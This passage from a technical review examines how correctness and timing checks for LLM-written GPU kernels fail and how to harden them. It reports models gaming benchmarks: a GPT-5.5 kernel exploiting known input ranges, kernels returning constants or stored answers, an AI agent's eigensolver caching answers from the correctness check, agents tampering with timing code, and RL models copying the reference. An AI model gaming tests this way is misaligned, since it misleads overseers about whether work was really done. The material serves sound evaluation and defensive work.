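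The prompt included the code that generates the test inputs, so the model had access to their shape and range. Zhang and colleagues call the exploit deliberate. The working fallback supports this, because a programmer who had forgotten about negative numbers would not have written a correct version for every other shape.

To catch such kernels, they ran each one on four versions of the inputs:

- the original numbers;
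- the numbers multiplied by 3, which can expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors;
- the numbers multiplied by 0.01, which can expose mistakes near zero, such as division by a tiny variance;
- the numbers multiplied by −1, which exposes kernels that rely on positive inputs.

A kernel had to pass on all four versions of the inputs, though only the original inputs counted toward its running time. A ReLU should return only zeros on the negated inputs, but GPT-5.5's kernel was off by as much as 1.0. The negated inputs exposed more failures than any other version.

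Scaling the inputs exposed a different kind of error, probably an unintentional one. One of GPT-5.5's kernels for group normalization, which rescales numbers by their mean and variance, computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula needs only one pass over the data, but it can lose most of the accurate digits when the two terms are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on the tripled ones and 0.089 on the shrunken ones.

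Testing the ReLU kernel on other shapes would have missed the exploit, because the kernel runs the correct code for every shape except the official one. To expose the exploit, a test must keep the official shape and change the input values.

With the hidden tests and a faster baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The other six models' kernels were slower still. Much of this fall came from the change of baseline rather than from wrong kernels. KernelBench's standard baseline left off TF32, a mode on recent NVIDIA GPUs in which matrix multiplications use only 19 of the 32 bits in an ordinary single-precision number. TF32 keeps the range of the numbers but drops some of their digits, which lets the GPU do the work up to eight times as fast on its Tensor Cores, units built for multiplying small matrices. Users switch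 it on with one line of PyTorch. A kernel could therefore look fast against the standard baseline just by using the Tensor Cores.

How much each cause contributed depends on the type of task. On the single operations of Level 1, the hidden tests cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the TF32 baseline cut it further to 0.90×. On the operation sequences of Level 2, the TF32 baseline alone cut the average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. TF32 speeds up matrix multiplications and convolutions, which dominate Level 2, while the operations that are easiest to fake are in Level 1.

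The counts of affected tasks show the same pattern. On 29 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one, and the TF32 baseline did not cut any model's speedup by half or more. All but three of these tasks are in Level 1. On another 53 tasks, the TF32 baseline at least halved some model's speedup, but no kernel that passed the standard test failed a hidden one. Six tasks showed both effects. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation in bfloat16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores anyway, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63× on Level 2, so the model can beat PyTorch on such tasks despite the 0.88× result.

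Testing on four fixed versions of the inputs still misses some wrong kernels. Zhang and colleagues, helped by two language models that read the code, found four more kernels that they considered hacks among 453 that had passed every check and beaten the baseline. One of these, by Kimi K2.6, was meant to compute the hinge loss, which here combines a square table of predictions with a list of targets and averages the result over about a billion entries. The kernel matched the targets to rows instead of columns. Because the predictions and targets are random and independent, the average is almost the same either way for all four versions. Inputs whose predictions depend on the target of their column would expose the mistake.

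Some errors show up only on inputs that random sampling will almost never produce. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, describe a kernel from Sakana's archive that should add up 64 numbers but ends its loop one step early, so it adds only half of them. The next operation, GELU, turns strongly negative numbers into almost exactly zero. With KernelBench's inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are strongly negative, so the right and wrong outputs are both close to zero. They would differ by more than the tolerance of 0.01 only if the half sum were above about −2.7, and in a simulation of 400,000 outputs it never rose above −3.7.

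Biberstein and colleagues found this bug with a system called Dirigo, which picks one position in the output and uses a solver to look for inputs that make the kernel and the reference differ there. They ran it on 6,988 of Sakana's Level 2 kernels, all of which had passed the usual comparison on random inputs, and found 600 faulty ones (8.6%). Many kernels in the archive are near-duplicates, so the 600 cover only 68 tasks. The real number of faulty kernels may be higher, because Dirigo ran out of time on 1,175 kernels and could not handle another 1,872. It also treats all numbers as exact, so it cannot detect rounding errors.

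### Array shapes

Softmax shows how a kernel can be right for one array size and wrong for another. Its formula, which makes the outputs add up to 1, is

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Kernels usually process a row in blocks of fixed width. If the width is four and the row has three numbers, the kernel has to fill the empty slot with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. If it uses 0 instead, the slot adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. For a row of three zeros, the correct output is 1/3 for each, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 numbers leaves no empty slot, so the faulty kernel still returns the correct output.

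This is one of the bugs that Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted in a collection of 24 small programs, most of them GPU kernels. Fifteen were correct, and nine contained transcription errors typical of language models, such as a forgotten square root or a missing factor of 0.5. A benchmark-style check on one fixed shape passed all nine faulty programs. Sarkar's own check, which varies the shapes, compares the output with a double-precision reference and sets a separate tolerance for each operation and number format, rejected all nine and passed the fifteen correct programs. With one more pair of kernels added, it gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU. Since Sarkar wrote both the bugs and the check, the perfect score is evidence that such errors can pass a fixed check, but it doesn't measure how often models make them.

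Catching the planted bugs requires different changes to the check. A missing factor of 0.5 makes the output wrong at nearly every shape, so the check misses it only if the tolerance is too loose. The softmax bug passes even with a tight tolerance if every row fills its blocks exactly.

In a follow-up experiment, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing inputs, with eight test cases per kernel for each. Rows of 128, 256 or 512 numbers never exposed either of the two softmax bugs. Rows of 1, 3 or 7 exposed one of them in every case and the other in 62% of cases. Across all ten faulty kernels, the small sizes raised the share of failing cases from 64% to 78% without any false rejects. However, an attention kernel that lacked a scaling factor failed in only 25% of cases with small sizes, compared with 50% for a mixture of small and large ones,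 so it makes sense to test both small and large sizes.

Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because programmers legitimately write kernels for one size, which is a good argument against varying them. Their example is a kernel by GPT-5.5 with a loop over exactly 64 channels. Because that number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can fully unroll the loop and keep the intermediate values in the fastest memory, and the kernel beat PyTorch by 2.2×. A test with 128 channels would reject this kernel, even though it is correct for every input its user may ever have.

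A kernel that fails at another size is wrong only if someone expects it to work at that size. The builder can settle this by stating the range of shapes in the task and testing awkward sizes within that range. The builder can also require the kernel to stop with an error outside the range, which is much less harmful than returning a plausible wrong answer.

### Tolerance and outputs near zero

An absolute tolerance is meaningless when it is larger than the correct answers. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), from a start-up whose agent writes GPU kernels, describes a kernel that merged a matrix multiplication, a dropout step and a softmax and reported a 104× speedup. Its softmax spreads a total of 1 over 16,384 classes, so a typical correct value is

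1 / 16,384 ≈ 0.00006

Wafer's test used 0.001 for both the absolute and the relative tolerance. When the correct value is 0.00006, the test therefore accepts anything from zero to about 0.00106, which is 17 times too large, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

Wafer's kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than an AMD MI300X allows, but the software version in use launched it anyway. The kernel read uninitialised memory and returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds. Wafer became suspicious because the chip could not have done the multiplication in that time, but the kernel passed again when the team tested it by hand with their existing defences.

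*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports the same problem on KernelBench with a larger softmax. Two kernels passed a task with 393,216 columns without doing the required computation. The correct values are about 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the tolerance of 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. A separate check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to library routines, and they made none. KernelBench-Verified has a tighter tolerance of 0.001, but a kernel that outputs only zeros would still pass on all four versions of the inputs, because tripling or negating the inputs leaves the outputs of such a wide softmax far below 0.001.

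A related problem is a task whose correct output hardly depends on the input. The average of a softmax over n numbers is always 1/n, because the outputs add up to 1. Subtracting 2 before a ReLU turns about 98% of standard normal inputs into zeros. METR removed 45 of the 250 KernelBench tasks for reasons like these, using much the same filters as Lange, Sun and colleagues did later. The count of 45 is from METR's own post; Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, which announced a revised benchmark, gives 43.

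The Stanford team preferred to repair tasks by moving operations that cancelled each other out or restoring missing layers, and it replaced a task only when it saw no way to fix it. It also kept some tasks that METR had flagged, reasoning that the same operations occur in real programs.

Zhang and colleagues found that, even after the revision, the correct output of three Level 2 tasks is always zero. One task takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the average of what is left, which is that same number. The result is zero, and the GELU that follows leaves it at zero. GPT-5.5 identified all three tasks and wrote kernels that return zeros, with speedups of 34×, 71× and 235×. No hidden test can reject these kernels, because they are right for every input. Zhang and colleagues found the tasks by running the reference alone, with three random seeds for each version of the inputs,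 and looking for outputs that never changed. They counted only exact constants, which explains why they excluded three tasks while METR excluded 45.

A builder can make that test more sensitive by running the reference on two unrelated inputs and checking whether the outputs match within the verifier's tolerance. If they do, a kernel can ignore its input and still pass.

### How tight a tolerance can be

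Rounding limits how far a builder can tighten the tolerance. When a kernel adds N numbers of similar size, the rounding errors partly cancel, and the relative error of the total is typically around

ε · √N, where ε ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for single precision

For a million numbers this gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. KernelBench's later tolerance for single precision is 10⁻⁴, so some correct kernels will fail it. Zhang and colleagues chose 10⁻³ for this reason. When they tried 10⁻⁴, the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. They attribute the rise to the stricter test rejecting kernels that add up many numbers, which tended to be slow.

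One tolerance for all tasks will always be too tight for some and too loose for others. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, instead measured how far known-correct kernels stray from a double-precision reference. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each run and set the tolerance to 1.5 times the value that 95% of those errors fell below. For attention in 16-bit numbers, this cut the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. Typical reductions were 100- to 200-fold.

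The tighter tolerances caught more bugs but also rejected some correct outputs:

| | Hand-picked tolerances | Calibrated tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases with a faulty kernel that fail | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
| Test cases with a correct kernel that fail | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

This trade-off suits a kernel search, where accepting a wrong kernel is worse than rejecting a correct one. The remaining 17.6% overstates the problem, because some of those cases use shapes at which the faulty softmax gives the right answer, and no tolerance should reject it there. But the evidence comes from seven planted bugs on one model of GPU, and the method can check a new kernel only if it already has a correct one for the same operation.

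Other methods avoid that requirement. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, run the reference itself in both single and double precision on each test input and take the difference as a measure of unavoidable rounding. They allow the candidate roughly four times that difference, and withhold a verdict if the relative part would exceed 0.001. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, derive an absolute tolerance from the formula above:

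atol ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

The last factor makes the tolerance depend on the size of the numbers. For Wafer's softmax, with N = 16,384 and a scale of 0.00006, the tolerance is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. An output of zero would exceed that tolerance by a factor of around 16,000.

Tolerance seems to matter about as much as the choice of inputs. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) introduced 10,303 small faults into correct CUDA code for 188 KernelBench tasks and counted how many each test protocol detected. KernelBench-Verified detected more than the older test, with hidden inputs adding 4.0 percentage points to the detection rate and a tighter tolerance adding 4.5. In the same experiment, tests that used a published recipe for generating harsh random inputs rejected correct kernels 107 times. On two tasks, the official reference differed from a double-precision calculation by more than the benchmark allows,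 so a perfectly accurate kernel could fail.

### Special values and number formats

Computers represent the result of an impossible operation such as 0/0 as NaN, short for "not a number". Arithmetic on a NaN normally gives another NaN, so one bad value spreads through a neural network and alerts whoever is training it. A kernel can stop this spread and still pass every test that uses only ordinary numbers. For example, a common way to write ReLU in CUDA is fmaxf(x, 0), which returns 0 when x is NaN, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

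Shah and Shrestha made this one of twelve checks, or gates, in their verifier. They ran it on 2,638 kernels from Dr. Kernel, a public collection of model-written kernels. The collection does not record correctness separately, so they treated a recorded speedup as a sign that its makers' test had accepted the kernel. The gates for gradients and hardware resources did not apply to these kernels. The other ten gave the following results. The rates exclude kernels that a gate could not evaluate.

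| What the gate requires | Kernels that failed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinity in the same places as in the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Right values on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Right values for other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| A single-precision running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Rounding within the derived bound when the order of a sum changes | 351 | 13.7% |
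| Right values in three number formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| The reference's treatment of extremely small numbers | 238 | 9.3% |
| Right values on an input that punishes a bad order of summation | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical output in five repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

In total, 62.1% of the kernels had at least one violation, and 1,043 kernels (39.5% of the total) had failures that did not depend on the choice of tolerance. These kernels mishandled NaN or infinity, gave different outputs in repeated runs, reused the memory of an earlier output, crashed, or did not run.

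Shah and Shrestha ran the same kernels through KernelBench's original test. It accepted 1,487 kernels that their verifier rejected and rejected only 14 that their verifier accepted. The imbalance alone doesn't establish which verdicts are right, because any stricter test would mostly disagree with a looser one by rejecting kernels the looser one accepts, but they read it as a sign of a systematic blind spot. Their other evidence is more useful. They traced 31 of the disputed cases by hand and judged 16 plainly broken, eight dependent on the tolerance and seven outside the scope of the test. One of the broken kernels returned NaN for an ordinary input of one million. Seven kernels of their own passed every applicable gate, although they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances.

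The main objection to the 39.5% figure is that it mostly measures how kernels handle NaN and infinity. Without the check on those values, the figure falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. A kernel's author may never have meant it to receive such values, and a user who gives it only finite numbers will see no difference.

Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so a kernel that returns an ordinary number where the module passes on a NaN has changed the behaviour. During their own work, two bugs produced NaNs, and they noticed the bugs only because the kernels passed the NaNs on. They add that 42.9% of the kernels still have a violation when the gate is left out.

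The reply is convincing for kernels used in training, where a hidden NaN can waste days of computing, but weaker for kernels that only handle clean data. The 42.9% is not conclusive either, since it includes failures on shapes and number formats that the original tests never tried. The 8.7% is the hardest figure to dispute, though even there some of the 62 kernels that did not run may have failed because of the software setup.

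The same disagreement affects KernelBench-Verified. One of the four surviving hacks is a GPT-5.5 kernel that computes running products of numbers between 0 and 1. After about 150 numbers, the product is too small for single precision and becomes zero. The kernel stops there and leaves zeros in the remaining positions. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hack that exploits the range of the inputs. But zero times any finite number is zero, so the shortcut changes the result only if a NaN or an infinity comes later in the row.

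A verifier that tests special values has to compare those in the kernel's output with those in the reference output. In Sarkar's experiment on test inputs, the most extreme inputs, which included NaN and infinity, led the check to reject faulty kernels in 99% of cases and correct kernels in 94%. It rejected correct kernels because it treated every NaN in an output as an error, even when the reference produced the same one. Shah and Shrestha avoid this by checking that NaNs and infinities appear in the same positions in both outputs and that the infinities have the same signs.

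Number formats need their own tests. A 16-bit floating-point number has so few digits that 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a kernel that counts ones with a 16-bit running total never gets past 2,048. Short sums don't reveal this error, and long sums of random positive and negative numbers may not either, because the total stays small. Testing a long sum of positive 16-bit numbers against a reference that keeps its total in single precision does reveal it.

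### Repeatability

Wafer eventually caught the faulty softmax kernel by running it several times on the same input and requiring bit-identical outputs. The kernel read garbage from memory that changed from run to run, so its outputs changed too. Wafer's older defences already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but they discarded the outputs.

Repeated runs can also expose races, in which one thread reads a value before another has finished writing it. The result then depends on which thread is faster, so the kernel may pass one test and fail the next. Of the 600 faulty kernels that Biberstein and colleagues found, 220 had races or other synchronisation errors. NVIDIA's debugging tool, compute-sanitizer, flagged all 220 but only 75 of the other 380. It is easy to add to a verifier, but it cannot replace a comparison of values.

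Requiring identical bits from every run can reject correct kernels. If many threads add their results to one total in whatever order they finish, the last digits may vary between runs. A builder can allow for this with a tight tolerance between runs. A tolerance of 0.001 would be too loose for Wafer's kernel, whose outputs could vary a great deal and still stay within 0.001 of each other.

A repeat test with identical inputs misses a kernel that stores its first answer and returns it every time. To catch it, the verifier must change the input values between calls without restarting the program. It should also keep the first output and check that the second call has not altered it. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04× that returned the same piece of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the previous one. Checking only the first output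 would also miss a kernel reported by Li and colleagues, which passed on its first run and failed on the next two, with a relative error of up to 17.8.

If the reference runs first, a candidate kernel that writes nothing may pick up the reference's leftover answer, as some of Sakana's kernels did. METR removed one implausibly fast result that it attributed to the same cause. Running the candidate kernel first eliminates the most obvious source of leftover answers.

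### Why published error rates differ

Estimates of how many accepted kernels are wrong range from a few percent to more than two thirds, largely because researchers count different things. Li and colleagues compared six existing verifiers with their own audit. In two large collections of generated CUDA kernels, 56.1% to 70.8% of the accepted kernels that the audit could decide broke a rule. Most of these kernels called a library routine to do work they were supposed to do themselves. The audit found evidence of wrong outputs in only 4.0% to 10.1%.

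The rule against library calls was their own strict reading, since the original prompts did not generally forbid them. Human reviewers, who allowed library calls that a kernel openly declared, put the overall share of violations at 44.2% to 51.6%. Someone who only wants fast and correct code may not mind a library call, but it defeats the purpose of measuring or training the skill of writing kernels.

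The figures for wrong outputs agree better. The 4.0% to 10.1% range is close to the 8.6% that Biberstein and colleagues found, and both rest partly on Sakana's archive. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 single-operation kernels from the same archive. Excluding failures on unsupported number formats, 43 (20.2%) failed at least one gate. Of those, 37 failed on other shapes, and only one gave wrong values on varied inputs at the usual shape. Simple operations may be easier to get right than the sequences of operations that Biberstein and colleagues examined.

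The six verifiers also rejected correct kernels. Of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, each verifier rejected between 9 and 21, or 5.2% to 12.2%. A loose tolerance therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier will accept correct kernels, and a builder should measure both how often it accepts wrong kernels and how often it rejects correct ones.

Stricter checking can leave the user with fewer kernels. Li and colleagues took 232 tasks with five candidate kernels each and had every verifier select one kernel or none per task. Their audit approved a kernel for only 62 tasks (26.7%), and at most two of those kernels were bad. The six existing verifiers selected kernels for 40.1% to 90.5% of the tasks, but between 15.1% and 40.5% of their selections were bad. A user who already has working PyTorch code can keep using it when no kernel passes, so the strict audit is the better choice in most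 cases.

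## Measuring whether a kernel is faster

A kernel that returns the right answers still has to run faster than the baseline, and timing it takes some care. The CPU, which runs the Python program, puts the kernel in a queue on the GPU, called a stream, and moves on to the next line without waiting for the kernel to finish. Timing only that line of Python would measure the few microseconds needed to submit the work, even if the work took a full second.

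### A standard timing run

MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* describes two ways to time a kernel. In the first, the harness starts an ordinary clock, calls the kernel, and makes the CPU wait for the GPU to finish (synchronisation) before stopping the clock. The result includes the time taken to run the Python code and start the kernel. In the second, the harness puts markers called GPU events in the stream before and after the kernel. The GPU records when it reaches each marker, and the difference is the kernel's time. Either method can give a fair comparison if the harness uses the same start and end points for the candidate and the baseline.

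The first call to a kernel usually gives an unrepresentative time. In an example from Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, a batch of matrix multiplications took 2,775.5 microseconds (µs) the first time and 22.4 µs the second, because most of the first call's time went to loading library code. Harnesses therefore run each kernel a few times before timing it.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel tasks from NVIDIA, describes a typical full procedure. Its harness does 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs in each of three trials and reports the mean. Before each timed run, it copies the inputs to new memory addresses and overwrites the L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the GPU. Otherwise, as *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement* explains, repeated runs on the same input could read it from the cache, while a real application might have to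 fetch new data from the slower main memory. Clearing the cache is partly a convention, since in a neural network the previous layer may have just written the input and left some of it in the cache.

No other program may use the GPU while a kernel is being timed. *KREX* (2026) points out that correctness tests can share the GPU, because other programs delay them without changing their results.

Lin and colleagues also fix the GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz, because its speed otherwise changes with load and temperature. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) reports a session in which the clock went from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz, so a kernel timed at the end could look 1.8 times as fast as an identical one timed at the start. A builder who can't fix the clock can alternate between the candidate and the baseline and rotate which goes first. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) leaves the clock free, times all the implementations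 back to back, takes the median of 120 measurements for each, and reports only the ratios between them.

### Kernels that are too short to time

Launching a kernel takes time even if the kernel does no work. NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* measured an average of 2.70 µs to launch an empty kernel on a server current at the time, with a standard deviation of 16%. This overhead is negligible for a kernel that runs for several milliseconds, but it can hide a real speedup or create a false one when a kernel runs for only a few microseconds.

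Suppose each launch adds 3 µs of overhead. If a candidate cuts the computation from 6 µs to 2 µs, the total time falls from 9 µs to 5 µs, so a threefold improvement in computation is measured as a 1.8× speedup. Suppose instead that the baseline makes three launches with 2 µs of computation each, for a total of 15 µs. A candidate that does the same 6 µs of computation in one launch takes 9 µs, a 1.67× speedup, although it computes nothing faster. That speedup is real for someone who works with small arrays, but it would disappear on large ones.

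Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks ran in microseconds on an H100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU. For version 0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence changed the array sizes to bring every task on Levels 1 and 2 into a range of roughly 1 to 15 milliseconds:

| Task | Original time | Time in v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.013 ms | 6.97 ms |
| Sum over one axis | 0.0148 ms | 5.41 ms |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 ms | 8.47 ms |
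| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 3.81 ms |

An overhead of 2.70 µs per launch would be a fifth of the original ReLU time and less than 1/2000 of the new one.

When a user needs the small size, the harness can time many calls together and divide by their number, rather than enlarge the arrays. *KernelFoundry* (2026) runs several calls before each synchronisation, and the harness in AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* records a sequence of calls that the GPU can replay for about a millisecond without launching each one separately. Grouping calls also reduces a larger error that comes from the CPU. When *What Irregularity Costs* timed single launches, the CPU sometimes went to sleep while it waited and took about 130 µs to wake up, so the slowest measurements of one implementation looked four times too long, although the kernel's own time had not changed.

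These errors need no cheating, and they can count against a candidate. Arellano, in *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, describes a harness that timed a reference kernel at 16.39 µs, compiled the candidate, and then timed it at 23.64 µs. During the 30 seconds of compilation, the operating system had moved the program to another CPU core, whose cache held none of the data needed for launching kernels. After ten warm-up runs the candidate took 18.45 µs. It had looked 44% slower than the reference when it was about 13% slower. (Arellano calls it 12% faster, which contradicts these timings.)

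### Work outside the timed interval

GPU events only mark progress in their own stream. If a kernel puts some of its work in a different stream, the GPU can record the end event before that work is finished, and the measured time is too short. Programmers can cause this by accident, and waiting for all streams before stopping the clock prevents it. Lin and colleagues go further and forbid extra streams, which also excludes some legitimate designs. Agents have also interfered with the timing code itself, so a harness should prevent the candidate from accessing that code and confirm after each run that it is unchanged. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for some form of reward hacking.

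A program can also do work before the clock starts, as did the eigensolver that led a competition with a time of 1.203 milliseconds, against 7.1 for the runner-up. msuiche's AI agent wrote both the program and the account of it. The task was to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large batches of symmetric matrices. The score was the geometric mean of the times on thirteen workloads (the thirteenth root of their product), which gives extreme values less weight than an ordinary average does.

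The competition's harness first checked each submission's answers on copies of the test matrices, then timed the submission in the same process on matrices with the same contents. The agent's program stored its answers during the check. In the timed runs, it recognised each batch from 256 sampled entries and returned the stored answer, so the 1.203 milliseconds were mostly lookup time. The harness cleared the L2 cache, but this does not affect answers stored in main memory.

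The stored answers were correct for these matrices, but the method could have failed on other inputs, because two different batches that agree at the 256 sampled positions would get the same stored answer.

Using new matrices for every timed run prevents this. If the harness repeats matrices, even secret ones, the kernel can store the answers during the first timed run and reuse them in the rest. A first run that is much slower than later ones is a warning sign, although ordinary loading time can produce the same pattern. If the real service often receives the same matrix twice, storing answers is a sensible optimisation, and the benchmark should then report separate times for new and repeated inputs.

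### The least time the hardware allows

A simple calculation can expose impossible speeds without any knowledge of how the error arose. Every kernel has to do its arithmetic and move its data, and the manufacturer publishes the highest rate at which a GPU can do each. The two can overlap, so the kernel takes at least as long as the slower one:

minimum time = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory bandwidth)

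Stanford Scaling Intelligence calculates the minimum time an H100 needs to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices in the 16-bit format BF16. Each of the 4096² outputs needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. The H100's peak rate is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The limit is the larger of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds. If a harness reports a shorter time for the full product, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel skipped part of the work. Even a time very close to the limit is worth checking, since real kernels rarely use the hardware perfectly.

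The same arithmetic applies to the faulty softmax kernel from Wafer, which reported 0.020 milliseconds on an AMD MI300X. Its first step multiplies a 128 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix of weights, which takes

2 × 128 × 16,384 × 16,384 ≈ 68.7 billion operations

AMD gives the chip's peak single-precision rate as 163.4 trillion operations per second, so this step alone needs at least 0.42 milliseconds. The reported time was 21 times too short. Wafer's post mistakenly puts the implied rate at roughly 1,000 times the chip's peak. The post counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which gives a ratio of only about 10.5.

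Even if the kernel had used 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak rate is eight times higher, the arithmetic would still take 0.05 milliseconds. Reading the weights would take longer. They are stored in single precision and occupy 1.07 billion bytes, which take 0.20 milliseconds to read at the chip's peak of 5.3 trillion bytes per second. The chip's largest cache holds 256 MB, a quarter of the weights, so the other three quarters would still have to be read from memory.

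The calculation also gives the maximum possible speedup. Wafer reported a speedup of 104.89×, so the PyTorch baseline took about 2.1 milliseconds. Reading all the weights from main memory would have limited a kernel's speedup to about 10×, and using single-precision arithmetic would have limited it to 5×. A builder can calculate these limits for each task before the search starts.

The limit can also replace the baseline as a yardstick. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.10) between a kernel's speedup over the PyTorch reference and its distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than the reference and still more than ten times slower than the limit, because the reference was so slow. Their benchmark therefore scores a kernel by

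score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

where K is the kernel's time, B that of an optimised baseline and L the limit. With L = 50 µs and B = 100 µs, a kernel that takes 100 µs scores 0.5, one that takes 75 µs scores 0.67 and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Lin and colleagues investigate any kernel that beats the limit, since either the kernel or the limit must be wrong.

The limit can be wrong because the builder normally calculates it from the amount of work in the reference code, and a correct kernel may do less. The shortcut that Sakana's system found for multiplying by a diagonal matrix skips nearly all of that work and is still correct. For two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16, it could in principle finish in 0.02 milliseconds, far below the limit of 0.138 milliseconds for an ordinary product. Code that runs faster than the limit should therefore be inspected, not automatically rejected.

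### False gains that stay within the limit

A check against physical limits won't catch a kernel that cheats modestly. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the limit is 0.2, a kernel can skip part of the computation and run 5× faster without looking impossible. The eigensolver would probably have passed this check too. Its largest workload read and wrote about 1.3 billion bytes, which takes only 0.17 milliseconds on the competition's GPU. A limit based on arithmetic is hard to set because the number of operations depends on the method and the matrix. On one workload with tightly clustered eigenvalues, a legitimate specialised method took 8.4 milliseconds, while a general one took more than 100.

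The best evidence on how often this matters comes from Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. At NVIDIA, they had three OpenAI models optimise kernels for 59 KernelBench tasks, with 40 attempts per task. In some runs, the models wrote in µCUTLASS, a compact language that a compiler turns into full kernel code. Hari and colleagues fixed the clock speed and used a profiler that measures only the time a kernel spends on the GPU, excluding launch overhead.

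They then checked every attempt in three ways:

- A speed check flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than the hardware limit. It used the limit for 16-bit arithmetic, so that kernels which legitimately used that format would pass.
- A language model compared the code with the reference and with a description of the work the task should require.
- A library check read the profiler's record of which kernels had run, and flagged attempts in which all of them came from existing libraries.

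The speed check seldom flagged anything, because most of the false gains were too small to break the limit. Across the 59 tasks, a kernel at the limit would have been 7.46 times as fast as PyTorch (geometric mean). The other two checks did most of the filtering. For GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS, filtering lowered the geometric mean speedup from 5.34× to 2.85×. For the weaker GPT-5-mini, also with µCUTLASS, excluding library-only solutions lowered it from 2.28× to 1.27×.

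GPT-5.2's excluded kernels often returned a constant or a stored result, which the weaker models' kernels rarely did. Once an agent found a trick, it tended to reuse it in later attempts. Hari and colleagues conclude that more capable models game the benchmark more, citing 306 excluded attempts for GPT-5.2 against 113 for GPT-5-mini. However, only GPT-5.2 had µCUTLASS in that comparison. With µCUTLASS, GPT-5-mini had 345 library-only attempts and another 50 that the language model judged to be gaming, which together exceed GPT-5.2's total. The results are better evidence that the models differ in which kinds of shortcut they take than in how many they take.

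The 2.85× figure also depends on what the language model counted as gaming. For example, the model rejected kernels that reinterpreted an array's layout without moving the data, which Hari and colleagues admit can be acceptable. It accepted kernels that stored a network's weights and would give outdated answers if the weights changed.

Telling the model not to cheat did not remove the need for checking. When Hari and colleagues added such instructions to GPT-5-mini's prompt, library-only attempts with µCUTLASS fell from 345 to 51, but attempts judged to be gaming rose from 50 to 95. Gaming fell in two of the other three set-ups and rose in the third.

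They also applied the language-model review to Sakana's published archive, starting with the fastest correct kernel for each task and moving to the next fastest whenever a kernel failed. They had to review 450 kernels to find acceptable ones for 52 of the 59 tasks. The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13× by Sakana's timings.

### What counts as doing the task

Many of the library-only solutions are correct and faster than the baseline, so whether they should count depends on what the task is for. An agent asked to write a kernel can call a library routine instead, copy the reference, or write a kernel and never run it, and in each case the outputs match and the timing is accurate.

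In early experiments for *Kevin*, the model trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels, training often rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for programs that did no new work. Some copied the PyTorch reference. Others inherited the reference's code and added nothing, or contained a faulty kernel and fell back on PyTorch when it failed.

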